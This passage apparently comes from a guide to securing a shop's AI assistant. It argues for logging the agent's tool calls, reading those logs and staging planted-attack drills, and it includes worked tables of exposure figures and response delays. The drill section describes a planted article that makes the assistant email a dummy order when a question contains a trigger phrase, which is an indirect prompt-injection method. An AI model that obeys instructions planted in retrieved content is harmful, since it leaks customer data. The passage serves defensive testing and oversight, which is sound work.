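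OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident by searching old records, which supports the usual argument for keeping records, that no inquiry is possible without them. But the search took place weeks after the access, so the records helped explain the access without preventing it.

The shop's case gives a rough idea of how much recording conversations and reading the records each help. Suppose the intruder received the details of 20 customers a day for 39 days, or 780 in all. The assistant had about 78,000 conversations in that time.

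| What the shop does | Customers exposed | Whom it can identify afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps no record of emails | 780 | Nobody, among 78,000 conversations |
| Records emails but never reads the log | 780 | All 780 |
| Records emails and checks new recipients daily | About 20 | All of them |

Even if nobody had read the log beforehand, the shop could use it to work out which customers to warn. Without it, the shop would have to warn tens of thousands of people who were never at risk, or warn nobody. That is a substantial benefit, and the shop gets it only if it was already keeping a log, because it can't create one afterwards. The critics are right that a log by itself would not have protected any customers. Their argument is a good reason to add a duty to read logs and to keep less text where nobody has a use for it, but a poor reason to stop recording what an agent does.

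One person could check each day's new outside recipients in a few minutes. But an agent can do a great deal of harm in an hour, so the shop still needs automatic alerts and spending limits for fast attacks.

### Testing the whole chain with a planted event

When the shop stages harmless attacks to test its alerts, it can also test the rest of the response, including the people who judge an alert, the person with authority to act and the companies that hold other records.

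For example, the shop could write its test article so that the assistant retrieves it and emails the dummy order only when a question contains an unusual phrase. A tester asks that question on a Saturday evening. One manager knows about the drill, can cancel it and writes down the time of each event. The results might look like this.

| Stage | Time | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant sends the email, and the log records it | Saturday 21:10 | None |
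| Software raises an alert | Saturday 21:25 | 15 minutes |
| Analyst judges the alert correctly | Monday 09:40 | 36 hours 15 minutes |
| Authorised person turns off the email tool | Monday 13:15 | 3 hours 35 minutes |

The response took just over 40 hours, and faster detection software could have shortened it by at most 15 minutes. The shop would gain far more from having someone on call at weekends who is allowed to turn off the tool. A drill on a Tuesday morning would not have revealed the problem. A weekend drill would be realistic, since OpenAI's two alerts came at weekends.

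In one drill, a tester can stop the tool-call log on a copy of the assistant and see whether anyone notices that the entries have stopped. In another, the shop can send a report to its public security address, as an outside researcher would, and time how long it takes to reach someone who understands it. OpenAI's warning to Services Australia went unread for a day and a half.

Staff should know that drills happen but not when. An analyst may assume a real alert is another test, much as OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue on 27 June. The shop can reduce this risk by having staff contain the problem before asking the manager whether it was planned. The manager should also keep a permanent record of each planted event, so that a later investigator doesn't mistake it for an attack.

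Planted alerts can help analysts stay attentive. Airport scanners use a similar method, inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. At two false alerts a day, the shop's analyst might read 60 a month without finding an attack. Adding three planted alerts would give the analyst something to find and show the shop how often the analyst misses them.

A few successful drills do not prove much. After 12 independent successes in a row, the shop could be 95% confident only that it would miss fewer than about 22% of similar events. It would need 59 successes to bring that upper limit below 5%, and an attacker could still use a method that none of the drills had covered. A single failure is much more informative, because the recorded times show where the response broke down. After fixing that part, the shop should repeat the drill at the same awkward hour.
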